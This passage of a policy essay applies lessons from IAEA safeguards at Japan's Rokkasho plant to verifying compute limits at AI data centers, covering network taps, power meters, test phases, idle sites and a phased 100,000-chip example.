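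Opening a rack can still interrupt a workload and expose confidential equipment, and workers may bury cables or put them behind walls. Inspectors would therefore do best to trace the network while the cables are exposed, looking for links that could carry data around their taps. Harack and colleagues likewise expect data centers to need intensive inspection at first, with later visits for hardware changes, random checks and challenge inspections requested by another state.

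Harack and colleagues write that nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip once a factory has made it, at least without destroying it. A thorough inspection of the data center building would therefore not reveal a hidden function in the chips.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. The fewer the owner has altered, the less likely inspectors are to find one. Suppose 25,000 chips fill about 350 racks, and inspectors open 50 of them. If the owner has altered 20 racks, the inspectors have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If the owner has altered five, the chance falls to 54 percent, and those five racks could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Random checks therefore need to be combined with other monitoring measures, as they did at Rokkasho.

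### Design data systems and authentication with the building

JNFL and the IAEA had serious problems because they designed data systems late and added authentication to finished equipment. The IAEA had already had a similar experience at Tokai, where the early attempts to retrofit safeguards were either unusable or inadequate, according to Johnson and Ehinger.

In a data center, the layout of the network determines what inspectors can see. Harack and colleagues think recording everything that chips exchange within a pod, a group of closely linked chips, would be impractical because there is so much data. They propose recording what enters and leaves each pod instead. An owner who has already built very large pods, or connected them in ways that bypass a single gateway, might have to rewire the site.

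Monitoring also needs space and power. Baker and colleagues write that analyzing the sensor data would probably require separate, trusted clusters. Some taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware beside the chips.

Both sides have to trust the equipment too, as with the shared systems at Rokkasho. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of installing independently designed recorders, one from each side and perhaps one from a third party, and comparing their output. If the recorders disagreed, everyone would know something was wrong, but not immediately which recorder was at fault.

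Johnson and Ehinger recommend that the inspectors' data system have no physical connection to the systems that run the plant, so that it cannot interfere with them. Interference is harder to prevent with a tap that sits in the path of the data, because a fault in the tap could slow or stop the workload. Owners will want to test for that before they accept the equipment.

This lesson is hard to apply because AI inspectors don't yet know what they need, just as the IAEA didn't early on at Rokkasho. A company building now can't install a device that nobody has finished designing, but it can leave spare rack space, accessible cable routes and room for meters, and avoid network designs that would be hard to monitor. These precautions would probably cost little compared with rebuilding, but some may turn out to be wrong.

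### Define a test phase with real workloads

At Rokkasho, only the active test could show whether the radiation detectors worked on plutonium, but it also produced the material the inspectors were there to monitor.

Network taps and power meters need a realistic test for the same reason. Artificial loads can show whether a meter works, but they may not resemble the mix of calculation, communication and waiting in a real training run. But a real training run counts toward the treaty's limits, and at Scher and colleagues' rates, 25,000 chips would pass the 10²² threshold in about seven minutes. Under their draft, any longer test run would need the inspectors' approval or an exemption from the treaty's technical body. That body can exempt specific activities, but the draft does not list commissioning as an example.

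A future agreement could set rules for the test phase. The company would declare each workload, stay under a fixed limit on total computing, and keep the chips disconnected from other sites. Testers could also run some undeclared work without warning the inspectors, to find out how much they miss.

There also needs to be a rule for any model the company trains during the test. Harack and colleagues describe a way to encrypt a model with one key from the company and one from the inspectors, so that neither can use it alone. The company could not benefit from the model until the inspectors released their key. It could also delete the model, whereas JNFL can't undo the separation of plutonium. But deletion is only enough if inspectors are confident that nobody made a copy, and their confidence depends partly on the taps they are still testing.

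The test phase should also have an end date, since Rokkasho's active test is still formally unfinished after 20 years. If a data center's test runs past its deadline, the simplest rule would be to switch the chips off until both sides agree on an extension. Otherwise the company could keep using the site commercially under rules written for a short trial.

### Pay for monitoring at an idle site

JNFL's schedules never allowed for the 18 years that inspectors have spent monitoring an idle plant. A data center can also stall if its grid connection is late, its owner runs out of money or a government orders a pause.

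Scher and colleagues propose several rules that would help. Owners would have to treat broken or surplus chips as working chips until the coalition certified their destruction. States would update their register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The technical body would have to approve each move, and inspectors could watch it.

Under the draft, the states on the coalition's executive council would fund the regular budget, so they might have to pay for years of inspections because a company missed its schedule. An agreement could require the owner to put money aside for monitoring before the chips arrive, which would also protect the inspectors if the owner went bankrupt.

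An idle data center is easier to make safe than an idle reprocessing plant. It has no radioactive waste to cool, so the owner can cut the power completely. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can use a shutdown as a fallback when they can't verify what chips are doing, provided they keep checking that the chips stay off. The owner also has a strong reason not to leave expensive chips unused for 18 years. The owner is more likely to move or replace them, which creates a problem for inspectors, who will have to track thousands of items entering and leaving the building.

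### Re-validate after a pause or a hardware change

Rokkasho needs a long series of checks before it restarts, while a data center would need a shorter series much more often. If 5 percent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed each year, workers would replace about 14 a day, and inspectors could not repeat the acceptance test after each replacement.

A sensible rule would match the checks to the change. When workers replace a chip with one of the same model, inspectors could check the new chip's serial number and reseal the rack. A new chip model, a new network or a long shutdown would require new tests of the affected equipment.

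A new chip model can make a working instrument misleading. If inspectors estimate computing from power use, and the owner installs chips that do twice as many calculations for the same electricity, the meter will still measure power correctly, but the old conversion will miss half the computing. A tank whose calibration no longer fits produces a similar error, but here the inspectors would know the date the error began if the owner declared the new chips.

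Inspectors may have to stop some of the chips to investigate a discrepancy. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA sometimes has a process line shut down while it recounts the inventory. Similarly, inspectors at a data center could ask for one pod to stop while the others keep working, which is another reason to build pods that they can check separately.

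### A 100,000-chip site in four phases

Suppose a company plans a site with 100,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, and will open it in four phases of 25,000 chips, three months apart. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, so each phase would use around 25 megawatts.

The inspectors could use the same schedule for every phase. They spend four weeks checking cables, racks and serial numbers before the power comes on. For the next two weeks, they test the taps and meters with artificial loads. The company then runs declared training workloads under a fixed limit for two weeks. If the equipment passes, the inspectors accept the phase and the company can begin permitted work. If not, the chips go off while engineers find the fault. (The durations are only illustrative.)

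| Layer | When it goes in | How inspectors test it | When they accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | At the chip factory | Examine samples on delivery, then check the software in the rack | Once for each chip model, then phase by phase |
| Network taps | While cables are exposed | Send known data through each link, then use real workloads | At the end of each phase's test |
| Power meters and other sensors | With the electrical equipment | Apply a known load, then use workloads of known size | At the end of each phase's test |
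| Whistleblower programs | Before construction | Send a trial report | Before phase one starts |
| Staff interviews | Before construction, as a condition of the site | Compare answers with the site's records | No single date, because interviews continue |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Compare findings with the declaration | Each state decides for itself |

The features inside the chips may not be ready for phase one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reasonably secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and owners would then need new or modified chips. The site might open with taps, meters and more inspectors, then add the chip features when the company replaces its chips.

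When the company connects phase two to phase one, it creates links that did not exist during the first test. Inspectors need to check those links before the two phases work together, because accepting each phase separately does not guarantee that the whole site is under control.

Phases one and two open on time, so 50,000 chips are in use. The chips for phase three are in their racks when the company learns that the phase's power supply will be two years late. With a temporary power connection, those chips could still complete a banned training run in 11 hours.

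The inspectors therefore record every serial number, seal the racks and watch the company disconnect phase three from the power supply and from the other phases. They leave a meter on the power line and cameras with their own tested lighting. In a two-hour gap like the one at Rokkasho in January 2023, the chips could complete less than a fifth of the run. But several gaps could add up, so inspectors would have to investigate each one.

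Other layers of monitoring can help during the wait. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, largely from their cooling equipment. Krawec suggests studying whether thermal images could also show how much energy a data center uses. If that works, another state might notice heat from a phase of the data center that is supposed to be off.

During the two years, the state updates its chip register at least eight times. The company then decides to replace the 25,000 unused chips with a model that is twice as fast. Inspectors have to follow the old chips to another declared site or watch them being destroyed. If one chip in a thousand went missing, those 25 chips would be more than the draft allows in an undeclared cluster.

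The new chips in phase three will raise the computing power of the whole four-phase site to that of 125,000 H100s, even though the number of chips is still 100,000. Inspectors need a new declaration, new conversion factors for the power meters and taps fast enough for the new network. They also have to renew any encryption keys that expired during the wait.

Phase three should then go through the whole acceptance test, because its earlier checks covered different chips. Phases one and two can keep running if their hardware and software have not changed, but inspectors have to recheck their links to phase three.

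To avoid the kind of delay that held up lighting repairs at Rokkasho, the owner and the inspectors can set separate acceptance and maintenance dates for each phase of a data center. No phase would then have to wait for another phase or for the whole site to be finished.

### Is Rokkasho a poor guide?

Someone could object that Rokkasho was too slow, too cooperative and too expensive to teach much about AI. The IAEA started work on the plant 19 years before the active test, while AI inspectors might have months. By the time they negotiated a system tailored to one site, its owner could be replacing the chips.

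The difference in speed is a serious problem for any plan that closely copies the IAEA's methods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement. But short construction times make early preparation more important, because inspectors have less time to correct a bad design. They could save time by approving a standard set of taps and meters once and using it at many sites. The IAEA could not do this at Rokkasho because it had never safeguarded a plant of that size.

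Cooperation is harder to replace. JNFL and Japan's government helped the IAEA at Rokkasho, whereas the United States and China might each expect the other to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes substantial political will to cooperate, and Harack and colleagues say most AI computation will remain unverifiable without it. But rivals can sometimes cooperate on equipment. Harack and colleagues note that American and Soviet teams developed nuclear verification tools together during the Cold War.

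Rokkasho can't show that monitoring would work against a hostile owner. Its failures are more relevant, because many of them, such as the 2023 camera blackout, did not require hostility. An uncooperative owner would have the same accidents and could also use them as an excuse.

The cost of monitoring is uncertain. Johnson and Ehinger write that some of the measures an expert forum recommended for Rokkasho proved more expensive and technically difficult than its members expected. The same could happen with AI data centers, since engineers have yet to build many of the devices inspectors would use. But the sites are valuable enough to support a large monitoring budget. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would be worth around $3.1 billion. One percent of that would provide $31 million for monitoring. Whether this would be enough depends largely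 on how many sites could share the same designs.

States could learn more from trials before they agree on a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls to test methods that a broader agreement might later need, including video walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the camera. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for outside teams to try to defeat the equipment. A pilot at a data center under construction could include a new phase, a planned shutdown and a change of chips, which would test most of the lessons from Rokkasho within a few years.
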